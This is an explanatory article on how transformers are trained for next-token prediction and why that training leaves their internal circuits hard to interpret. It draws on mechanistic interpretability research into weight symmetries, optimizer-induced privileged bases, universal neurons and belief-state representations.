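# Why training transformers to predict the next word leaves their internal circuits hard to read, and what mechanistic interpretability tries to recover

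## How a transformer is trained to predict the next word

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Nearly all of them use a design called the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Developers choose a transformer's layout, fill it with random numbers, and let an automatic procedure adjust those numbers (billions of them in a large model) until the predictions are good, rather than writing the rules for predicting text themselves.

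Anyone with the finished model file can inspect every number in it, but nobody has a readable account of the computation they carry out. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover one. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe its aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program written for people to read. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point to a practical need for such an account, since creators and users were still discovering abilities in large models, some of them harmful, years after training.

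One short piece of text can show what the numbers do and how training set their values, which helps explain why the account is missing.

### From text to vectors

*Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), uses the example "So long and thanks for", a fragment from Douglas Adams whose next word is "all". The model in the example is a decoder-only transformer, the type behind GPT, Claude and Llama, which predicts each item of text using only the items before it.

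Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, compare ways of cutting "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Single characters give a long sequence of 36 tokens. Whole words give only 7, but the vocabulary has to be very large and the model cannot handle words outside it. As a compromise, current models use single tokens for common words and build other words from fragments such as "ing" and "pre". In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, which have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, "Ralph" with a space before it is one token, but at the start of a paragraph it splits into "R" and "alph". For simplicity, this section treats "So long and thanks for" as five tokens.

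The model then looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, to get a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. The original transformer used 512 numbers per token. Most of the small models in Elhage and colleagues' study used 768, and large models can use tens of thousands. The vector for "thanks" in this table is the same whatever text surrounds it, so the model has to work out anything specific to this sentence in later steps.

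### The residual stream as a running sum

A transformer is a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, each containing an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layer. Each of the five token positions keeps its own vector, called the residual stream, all the way up the stack. A component reads this vector by multiplying it by a matrix, computes a result, and adds that result back to the vector. Components never overwrite the vector, so they can remove something from it only by adding its negative.

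So the vector that comes out at the top, at the position of "for", is a plain sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} h + \sum_{\text{MLP layers}} m$$

Here $h$ is what one attention head added at that position and $m$ is what one MLP layer added. A last matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, converts $x_{\text{final}}$ into one score per vocabulary token, the logit. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then adding, so the logits split up in the same way. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use this to measure how much each head and each MLP layer contributed directly to a prediction. (There is a complication. Transformers rescale the vector before each read, by an amount that depends on the text, so the split is exact only once that scale is held fixed.)

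The simplest term, $W_U x_{\text{embedding}}$, skips every layer. It depends on the current token alone, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow that token. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which is often followed by "Obama".

### Attention heads and MLP neurons

Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one token position to another. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, show why a model needs them using the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". If the next words are "was too tired", "it" refers to the chicken, and if they are "was too wide", "it" refers to the road. A useful vector at the position of "it" therefore has to draw on both "chicken" and "road".

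A head has two halves. The query-key half (QK) determines where to read. The head multiplies the vector at the current position $i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the vector at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. A query and a key that line up give a high score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

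$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query, often 64 or 128. The output-value half (OV) determines what the head copies. It passes each earlier vector through two more matrices, and the head adds up the results in proportion to the attention weights:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

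Suppose a head at "for" gives a weight of 0.7 to "thanks", 0.2 to "long" and 0.1 to "for" itself. The head then adds 0.7 times the OV version of "thanks", 0.2 times that of "long" and 0.1 times that of "for".

The split between an attention head's QK and OV halves affects the model's behavior. In models with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues found heads that help complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK half links "in" and "at" back to "keep". The OV half then makes words that tend to go with "keep" more likely, but it has no access to whether the current word is "in" or "at", so the same head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This mistake is baffling if you look only at the model's outputs, but its cause is obvious from the head's matrices.

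The usual description of attention stacks the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one matrix, which runs fast on the hardware. Elhage and colleagues showed that this equals a sum of separate heads, each with its own output matrix. Writing it as a sum lets a person consider one head at a time.

MLP layers work on each position separately. Their hidden units are the neurons, and the original transformer had 2,048 of them per layer for a stream of 512 numbers. Each neuron has a list of input weights $w^{\text{in}}$ and a list of output weights $w^{\text{out}}$. The neuron multiplies the residual stream by its input weights, adds up the products, and passes the total through a bent function $g$ (the simplest one replaces negative numbers with zero). The result scales the output list, which goes into the stream:

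$$m = \sum_{u} g\!\left(w^{\text{in}}_u \cdot x\right) w^{\text{out}}_u$$

Ferrando and colleagues describe a common view of the MLP layer, in which the input weights detect a pattern and the output weights hold what to add when the pattern appears. If researchers record a head's attention weights and hold them fixed, the rest of the head is linear, and a chain of such heads can be combined into a single matrix. An MLP layer can't be simplified this way because $g$ is nonlinear, which makes the network harder to read. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their study, partly because they had made much less progress in understanding them.

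### The next-token loss

At the transformer's output, softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Jurafsky and Martin work through an example for "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The last column below adds the model's loss if each token were the correct next one.

| Candidate | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability | Loss if this token comes next (computed before rounding) |
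|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 | 1.91 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 2.51 |

That cost is the next-token loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{correct next token})$$

The loss is 1.39 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.25, and 0.69 when the probability is 0.5. Each doubling of the probability lowers the loss by 0.69, and the loss is zero at a probability of 1. A model that assigned equal probability to 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 on every prediction. The loss does not depend on how the model distributes the remaining probability among the wrong tokens.

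The text supplies the right answers, so no one has to label anything. Training scores a prediction at every position. The correct word is "long" after "So", then "and" after "So long". Even if the model gets one wrong, it receives the true text when predicting the next. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all these positions, across an enormous body of writing. Dolma, one openly available collection, holds three trillion tokens.

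### Gradient descent, and what makes the training monolithic

A weight is a number, set by training, that fixes the strength of one connection. All the matrices above consist of weights. Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode for a training step takes a piece of text, runs it through the network, computes the loss, and then updates the weights, which they write together as $\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \cdot \nabla \text{loss}(\theta)$$

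The gradient, $\nabla \text{loss}$, has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. The update therefore lowers weights whose increase would raise the loss, raises those whose increase would reduce it, and barely changes those that have little effect on it. The learning rate $\eta$ keeps the step small. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. Developers usually use a refinement of this update rule, such as Adam.

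In the toy example, with "all" as the right answer, the gradient at the four logits is −0.56, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 (the predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted for the right token). The step should push the logit for "all" up and the other three down. Those logits were computed from a sum to which every head and every MLP layer contributed, so the gradient is passed back to all of them, then to the earlier components whose output they used, and finally to the embedding of "So". Each entry in the gradient for the weights describes how the loss would change if one weight changed slightly and the rest stayed fixed, but the step changes all the weights at once. This works because the steps are small enough for the separate improvements to roughly add up.

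Training adjusts all of a transformer's weights together in response to a single score for the whole network, and nobody assigns any part a job in advance. A programmer writing a next-word predictor by hand might instead write one module that finds the subject of a sentence, so that "The keys to the cabinet" gets "are" and not "is", and another that stores who wrote famous books. The programmer could test each module separately and, when the program wrongly predicted "is", use the module names to decide where to look. In a transformer, a name like "head 5 of layer 9" gives a part's location but not its function.

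Before training, the designers fix the number of layers and heads, and they build the model so that only heads carry information between positions. These choices limit the kind of operation each part can perform but don't determine what subject matter it handles. OpenAI made the same distinction in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), saying that its staff design the rules of training but not the specific behaviors.

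Next-token training (pretraining) is only the first stage of training a chatbot. Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same loss, and afterward on people's preferences between responses, using a different score. Both later stages build on the pretrained weights, and neither specifies what any particular head or neuron should do.

### Visible weights, opaque network

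After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes a text, change from one text to the next. The output of $g$ for one neuron at the word "for" is an activation, and so is every number in the residual stream.

Researchers can inspect a model's weights and activations directly, but an explanation needs larger units. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, for instance that the text is in French or that a bracket is still open. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in activation space, so that the property is present to the degree that the activation vector points that way. Bereska and Gavves report an exception, in which some models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Many neurons do not correspond to a single feature. The leading explanation is superposition, in which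 a model represents more features than it has dimensions to hold them. Bereska and Gavves therefore offer one definition of features as whatever a network would use individual neurons to represent if it had enough neurons.

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text, are among the best-known examples. Many of the connections in a circuit are not stored anywhere, so researchers have to calculate them. For example, when a neuron in layer 20 responds to something that a head in layer 3 wrote, the strength of the link is a product of the head's output weights and the neuron's input weights.

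A network is opaque when people with access can inspect all of its weights but there is still no known human-readable description of what it computes. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, but the models are as opaque in this sense as those whose weights other companies keep secret.

With full access to a model that has 12 layers of 12 heads each, researchers can use the running sum to split the logit for "all" into 157 shares: 144 from heads, 12 from MLP layers and one from the embedding. If one head's share is 0.3, that figure is exact (given the rescaling), but it does not show what in the text the head was responding to, or whether it would do the same in another sentence. It also omits the head's indirect effects through later components that read its output. Splitting the MLP layers into neurons, at the usual four per stream dimension, turns their 12 shares into 36,864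 without answering any of these questions.

Elhage and colleagues compare the task to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program, the machine-level version that a computer runs. The comparison is slightly imperfect because a compiled program normally starts as source code, while a transformer does not. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (July 2026), Sawant and Krejčí still described the internal decision-making of large language models as largely opaque.

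A transformer can be hard to read because of its size alone. For models with one attention layer and no MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues rewrote all the weights as tables relating tokens to tokens, so that every entry has a plain meaning. The OV half of a typical head in these models has fewer than 100,000 weights of its own, but multiplying it out over the vocabulary gives a table of about 2.5 billion entries. They judged that no algorithmic mystery remained and that they understood the model about as well as one understands a large database, though it contained far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

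## What the training objective leaves undetermined

Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models were hard to read only because they were so large. Larger transformers have a further problem, which is that the training score has no term for how a network arranges its computation. The usual argument for why this matters has four steps:

1. The next-token loss depends on the weights only through the probabilities the model outputs.
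2. Many different settings of the weights give the same probabilities on every text.
3. Nothing in the loss rewards a readable setting over an unreadable one.
4. So nothing in the loss selects a readable arrangement.

The loss, $-\log p$, depends only on $p$, the probability the network assigns to the correct next word. Two networks with identical outputs therefore have identical losses, however differently they work inside, and the task of predicting text can shape a network's internals only through its outputs. Developers usually add a small penalty on large weights, called weight decay, which depends directly on the weights, but a network with small weights can be as hard to interpret as any other.

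The loss scores a readable network and an unreadable one equally if they make the same predictions, so it doesn't by itself explain why trained networks are hard to read. Either unreadable arrangements must also be much more common among good predictors, or the training procedure must lead to them more often.

### Different weights, same outputs

The second step needs proof, and for transformers exact proofs exist. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys symmetries, which are changes to a network's weights that leave its output the same on every input. The simplest symmetry swaps two neurons in an MLP layer, along with their input and output weights. The layer adds up its neurons' contributions, so their order doesn't affect the output. A layer of 2,048 neurons has 2,048! possible orders, a number with almost 5,900 digits, but none is harder to read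 than any other because they all contain the same neurons, numbered differently.

Attention heads allow something more troublesome. A head's scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the dot product of query and key, so for any invertible matrix $A$:

$$(A W_Q x_i)\cdot(A^{-\top} W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top A^\top A^{-\top} W_K x_j = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$$

(In papers that write vectors as rows, the same change replaces $W_Q$ with $W_Q A$ and $W_K$ with $W_K A^{-\top}$.) With queries of length 64, $A$ has 4,096 entries, and almost any choice of them leaves the attention scores unchanged. The output-value half has the same freedom, since replacing $W_V$ with $B W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O B^{-1}$ leaves their product unchanged.

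This makes the individual entries of a query close to meaningless. If the third entry indicated plural nouns, a typical $A$ would spread that information across all 64 entries. Researchers can avoid the problem by studying the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which is the same for every $A$.

The residual stream has this freedom on the scale of the whole network. Pick a rotation $R$, multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$, and correct every matrix that reads from it by $R^\top$. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, gives the rule in this form. The correction cancels the rotation at each read:

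$$(W_{\text{read}} R^\top)(R x) = W_{\text{read}}\, x$$

Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the model's weight matrices to compensate changes the numbers in the stream but leaves every attention weight, neuron activation and logit unchanged. Suppose a stream has just two numbers, the first equal to 1 when the text is in French and the second equal to 1 when a bracket is open. After a 45-degree rotation, French text gives (0.71, 0.71) and an open bracket gives (−0.71, 0.71), so each number now depends on both properties. In a stream of 1,280 numbers, a random rotation would spread each feature across all of them, with each number holding about 3% of the feature's size.

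Rotations therefore make the residual stream harder to interpret one number at a time. Researchers who look for directions instead lose nothing in principle, because rotation preserves lengths and angles, but they have to search infinitely many candidates rather than 1,280 labeled ones.

### Where normalization and position encoding intervene

Normalization, the rescaling before each read, limits which of these changes a model allows. RMSNorm, used in Llama and Qwen models, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotation preserves but stretching does not. It then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that if the gains stay in place and distinguish the coordinates, the only rotations or reflections that still work are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs.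 LayerNorm, an older version that also subtracts the average of the coordinates, allows only reordering and flipping all the signs together. Sweeney applied permitted changes to seven models, and no logit moved by more than about 0.0001. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, moved logits by more than 100.

For RMSNorm this limit is partly bookkeeping. Anyone can multiply the gains into the neighboring matrices, after which every rotation works again.

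Position encoding can impose a firmer limit. The original transformer added a position vector to each token's embedding, which leaves $A$ free. Many current models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of query and key entries by an angle that depends on position. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) showed that with rotary encoding, $A$ can only rotate and scale each pair separately. For queries of length 64, this reduces the free numbers from 4,096 to 64. The output-value half keeps all its freedom. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses such symmetries to compress models, does not use the remaining query-key rotations because there are too few to help.

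### The same picture from two different networks

These symmetries all express the same computation in different coordinates, so the problem they pose is finding good coordinates. But the loss may also leave the computation itself undetermined. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks whose outputs match but whose computations seem to differ.

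Kumar and colleagues started from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm produced the next generation. A small network generated each image by taking each pixel's position and distance from the center and returning its color. One line of descent led to a skull. They rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that computes the same thing. They then trained a network with the same layout from new random weights, using gradient descent. It learned to give the skull's color at every pixel, and its image looks identical to the original.

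The only inputs are pixel positions, so the researchers could draw each hidden neuron's response as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. There are only 24 distinct pictures in the whole network. The trained network is a patchwork of many more, and nothing in its 12 hidden layers is symmetric. The team also varied one weight at a time. Some weights in the bred network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, but every weight in the trained network just distorted the image. (They displayed the sweeps that showed each network at its best, and published all of them.)

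Kumar and colleagues call the trained arrangement a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network computes the same regularity in several separate places, here once for each side of the face, and entangled because changing one property also disturbs unrelated ones.

The trained network still looked disordered when the team checked whether it was a rotated version of a tidy one. They tried new axes, chosen by how much the activations vary along them, and also moved the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The bred network still varied in sensible ways. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this gap in terms of intervention, since two networks can match on every observed output but differ once someone changes something inside them.

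This is convincing for the skull, but much less so for language models. Each of these networks learned one picture from three inputs, whereas a language model's training data contains any important regularity in a huge number of forms, so it might be worthwhile for the model to compute the regularity once and reuse it. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest training on many skulls, but they did not run that experiment.

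The comparison also depends on a very unusual network. People chose its ancestors by eye, and symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, well before anything resembled a skull. So the bred network shows that a readable arrangement exists, but not that such arrangements are common. The evolutionary algorithm alone doesn't seem to explain the readable arrangement. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, the same kind of algorithm produced much more bloated networks when Picbreeder images were set as fixed targets.

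Kumar and colleagues' direct evidence about language models is mostly behavioral. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three tries, but gave the wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three. GPT-4 got both right. Separate circuits for adding stationery and animals would explain GPT-3's mistake, but so would a single adding circuit that received a garbled input from the animal sentence. Kumar and colleagues also cite studies of models' internals that found collections of narrow rules for arithmetic and for the board game Othello. They call the overall evidence suggestive, which seems right.

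### Axes that training favors

The main objection to the argument from the loss is that the training procedure can favor some arrangements over others even when their loss is the same. If it favored readable arrangements, it wouldn't matter much that the loss doesn't.

Some directions do have a special status, and researchers call a set of such axes a privileged basis. MLP neurons have one by design, because the bent function $g$ acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have totals of 1 and −1, and $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero, the result is (1, 0). If the totals are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which $g$ doesn't change. Rotating back gives (1, −1), with the negative number still there. So neurons, unlike the coordinates of the stream, can't be freely rotated. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that RMSNorm keeps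 its rotational freedom because no function like $g$ comes directly after it.

In practice the residual stream does have special axes, although this reasoning predicts that it should not. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 numbers, and found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. They measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. If features point in random directions, the numbers in the stream should follow a bell curve. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, and fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated the same activations.

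They then tested possible causes. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all axes alike did not remove the extreme values. Next they trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. These models predicted text just as well and had a stream kurtosis of about 3, but when all layers shared one rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for computing. That left the Adam optimizer as the leading candidate.

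Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the weight's step by the square root of that average. A weight with a small gradient therefore moves about as far as one with a large gradient. Because Adam does this division separately for each weight, its updates depend on the choice of axes, whereas in plain gradient descent (often called SGD), rotating the network just rotates every step.

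Later experiments confirmed the suspicion that Adam was responsible. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with SGD plus momentum. Kurtosis rose more than 100 above the bell-curve value of 3 with Adam and stayed at that value with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), Kaul, Ma and colleagues measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with SGD on GPT-2 models. Their SGD model predicted text worse, so the first comparison, made at equal loss, is cleaner. Kaul, Ma and colleagues also built a variant of Adam that works in rotated coordinates, which removed the extreme values without hurting performance.

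Adam also breaks the query-key symmetry. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. Both models in a pair started out computing exactly the same function, but one had its queries and keys rotated. After a single step of Adam, their outputs differed about ten thousand times more than those of a control pair that differed only by tiny random noise. By the end of training, their $W_Q^\top W_K$ products, which the rotation leaves unchanged, differed by 56%. With SGD, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the control pairs.

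The objection is correct that training favors some solutions over others, but this bias has little to do with readability. Kaul and colleagues found that the extreme values sit in the same coordinates whatever the text, and suspect that those coordinates represent nothing meaningful in the input. The bias also changes with the optimizer. Muon, a newer method, rescales whole matrices rather than single weights, and Singh found that it respects the query-key symmetry as SGD does. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), the large model Kimi K2 was pretrained with a variant of Muon, though developers usually still use Adam for embeddings.

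### Neurons that recur across training runs

If the architecture and optimizer together determined the arrangement, separate training runs should produce the same parts. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this on five GPT-2 models that differed in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most strongly with it over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation found in a randomly rotated layer, to see how much the match depended on the neuron axes themselves.

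In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) scored above 0.5, the cutoff for calling a neuron universal. In the small model, about 4% did. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another to medical text.

This is probably the best evidence that training sometimes finds readable parts without any reward for doing so. But at least 95% of neurons had no close counterpart in the other runs. The other models may well represent the same features in combinations of neurons, which a search for one-to-one matches would miss.

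*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became steadily more common, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Replacing their activations with a constant such as zero (ablation) raised the loss significantly, so the models depend on them.

The residual stream shows a similar pattern. Sweeney compared models from separate pretraining runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and could reliably match only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates. Among models fine-tuned from the same base, 96% to 100% of coordinates stayed in the same position. The separate runs differed in more than their random seed, so this comparison is less controlled than the GPT-2 one. Still, a coordinate's role seems to depend much more on the particular training run than on the task.

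### Selection or condensation

Two common pictures of how gradient descent builds circuits differ on how much the history of training matters. In the selection picture, random weights already contain many faint fragments of useful circuits, such as a head that attends slightly more to the previous token and a neuron that happens to respond to what that head copies. Training strengthens the fragments that help, and the others fade. In the condensation picture, no part has a recognizable function at first. Training gradually shifts the whole network toward better predictions, and as it does, the computation becomes concentrated in fewer, stronger parts.

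If selection is right, researchers should be able to trace a finished circuit back to the randomly initialized network, different seeds should give different circuits, and several fragments that do the same job might all survive. Under condensation, the data should matter more than the seed, so runs with different seeds should converge on similar circuits. Early checkpoints should contain diffuse versions of those circuits, with no clear starting point.

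A toy calculation shows how much can depend on the optimizer. Suppose a circuit has two links in a row with strengths $u$ and $v$, so that it contributes $uv$ to the output. The gradient for $u$ is proportional to $v$, and the gradient for $v$ is proportional to $u$, so each link grows faster when the other is stronger. Suppose also that two such fragments compute the same thing, each with $u = v$, and that training continues until their contributions add up to 1. Gradient descent with small steps multiplies the link strengths in both fragments by the same factor, while an idealized form of Adam adds the same amount to each.

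| Starting strengths of the two fragments | Final shares, gradient descent | Final shares, idealized Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.01 | 99% and 1% | 56% and 44% |
| 0.1 and 0.08 | 61% and 39% | 51% and 49% |

With gradient descent, a fragment that starts much stronger than the others comes to dominate, as in the selection picture, but two similar fragments both remain. With Adam, even a very weak fragment ends up with a large share. Neither method merges the duplicates, because the loss depends only on the total. Simple weight decay wouldn't remove them under gradient descent either, since it shrinks both by the same percentage. This is roughly the duplication that Kumar and colleagues call fracture.

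Real networks are far more complicated, but some experimental results are consistent with this. Singh measured the effective number of independent directions that training added to $W_Q^\top W_K$ in the small addition models, and found 12.3 with SGD and 17.1 with Adam. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) found in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that gradient descent learned the largest component of a problem first, whereas a simplified Muon learned all the components at the same time. Gradual, one-at-a-time formation may therefore depend partly on the optimizer.

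There is also some evidence that training runs settle into a particular solution early, which fits selection better. Singh averaged the weights of pairs of models trained on text. For rotated pairs trained with Adam from the start, averaging raised the loss by 0.052 even after realignment. Averaging copies that had shared a short initial stretch of training did not raise the loss.

Grokking, in which a small network memorizes its training examples and only much later learns a general rule, supports condensation. Kumar and colleagues cite a suggestion that grokking can include a "cleanup" period in which the network discards its memorizing circuits. A network could therefore select fragments early and tidy them up later. But grokking depends on the amount of data and the strength of weight decay, and nobody knows how often cleanup happens in a large language model that is learning many skills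 at once.

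## What next-word prediction itself contributes

Kumar and colleagues' trained skull network became tangled without processing any words, so next-word prediction can't be the only cause of unreadable circuits. Image classifiers, which learn to label photographs, can also be hard to read. Their loss has the same form as a language model's, but they process no text and each picture has one answer. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons are a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, an early classifier, because it distributes its representations over many of them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) recalls that early researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, a classifier known for a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

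Cammarata also reports that later improvements to the architecture make 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. He describes the essay as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, architecture alone can determine whether a classifier's neurons are readable.

Next-word prediction could still make matters worse, and there are several specific ways it might.

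### One loss for every skill

Predicting text well requires grammar after "The keys to the cabinet", a fact after "The capital of Texas is", arithmetic after "17 + 25 =" and a count of open brackets in code. The training score is one average over all these predictions, and most skills matter on only a tiny share of tokens.

Suppose a fact is relevant once in ten million tokens, and learning it raises the probability of the right token there from 0.1 to 0.8. The loss at that token falls by 2.08, but the average loss falls by only about 0.0000002. A collection the size of Dolma would still contain about 300,000 such places, so the model has many chances to learn the fact. A large model can learn an enormous number of skills like this, nearly all of them unused on any given token, which is the condition under which superposition causes the least interference.

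*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many neurons 23 open models need on each token. It kept only the most strongly activated neurons, set the rest to zero, and measured how many had to stay for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the required share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the required number rose about twentyfold. This suggests that a large model can do without most of its neurons on a typical token, but that a full explanation of one prediction would involve far more neurons than in a small model.

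These numbers are consistent with the idea that breadth makes models harder to read, but testing it would require comparing similar models trained on broad and narrow text. The breadth comes as much from the text as from the task. A model trained to fill in blanked-out words from the same collection would need most of the same skills, while a next-word predictor trained only on children's stories would need far fewer.

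### Tracking the hidden state of the source

A second difficulty is that the text usually doesn't reveal everything that determines what comes next. A good predictor has to infer the rest, such as who is speaking or what a program's variables currently contain. Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of the study of prediction in chaotic systems, describes this inference mathematically using belief states, which are probability distributions over the hidden states the source might be in, given the text so far.

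*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random digit. The source has three hidden states, one for each step in the cycle. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point in the cycle should update their beliefs about the current state as follows.

| Digits seen | Belief: fixed 0 is next | Belief: fixed 1 is next | Belief: random digit is next | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
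|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ is a matrix of the probabilities that the source emits token $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, then

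$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

After either 10 or 01, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so distinguishing the two doesn't lower the loss at that position. But if the next digit is 0, then 100 must be followed by 1 and 010 by 0. A recurrent network carries forward only a summary of the past, so it has to preserve the distinction to predict optimally. A transformer can look back at the earlier digits, which weakens the theoretical argument, so Shai and colleagues treated its conclusion as a hypothesis and tested it.

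Their main test used a source called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal. The team trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and fitted a linear map from its 64-number residual stream to the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared in the mapped activations and became sharper as training went on. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and applied it to the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, every point landed near the center of the triangle, so the fitting alone didn't produce the fractal.

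A second source emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has five hidden states, but an optimal observer needs 36 belief states because it must work out from the digits where the source is in its cycle. The full geometry of these belief states appeared only when the researchers joined the activations from all the layers of the trained transformer. Distances between these activations closely matched the distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched differences in the next-token predictions much less well (0.31).

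This result shows that a next-token predictor can carry a lot of information that its current prediction doesn't reveal, and can spread that information over several layers, which makes the network harder to read. But the researchers knew from the theory what picture to look for, and they found it with a simple linear map. Training produced a more readable arrangement in this case than the loss required, since Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the 36-belief task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

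It's much less clear how far this extends to language. Shai and colleagues used sources with three to five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens, whereas nobody can list the hidden states behind internet text. Shai and colleagues expect that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so the model would have to compress it. They also showed only that the geometry is present and didn't test whether the transformer uses it to update its beliefs.

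Later work by Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which suggests that it comes more from the prediction task than from attention. There is also some evidence from the board game Othello that models use such representations, with the board position corresponding to the belief state. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that a transformer trained on Othello moves represents the board linearly, and that editing this representation affects the model's output.

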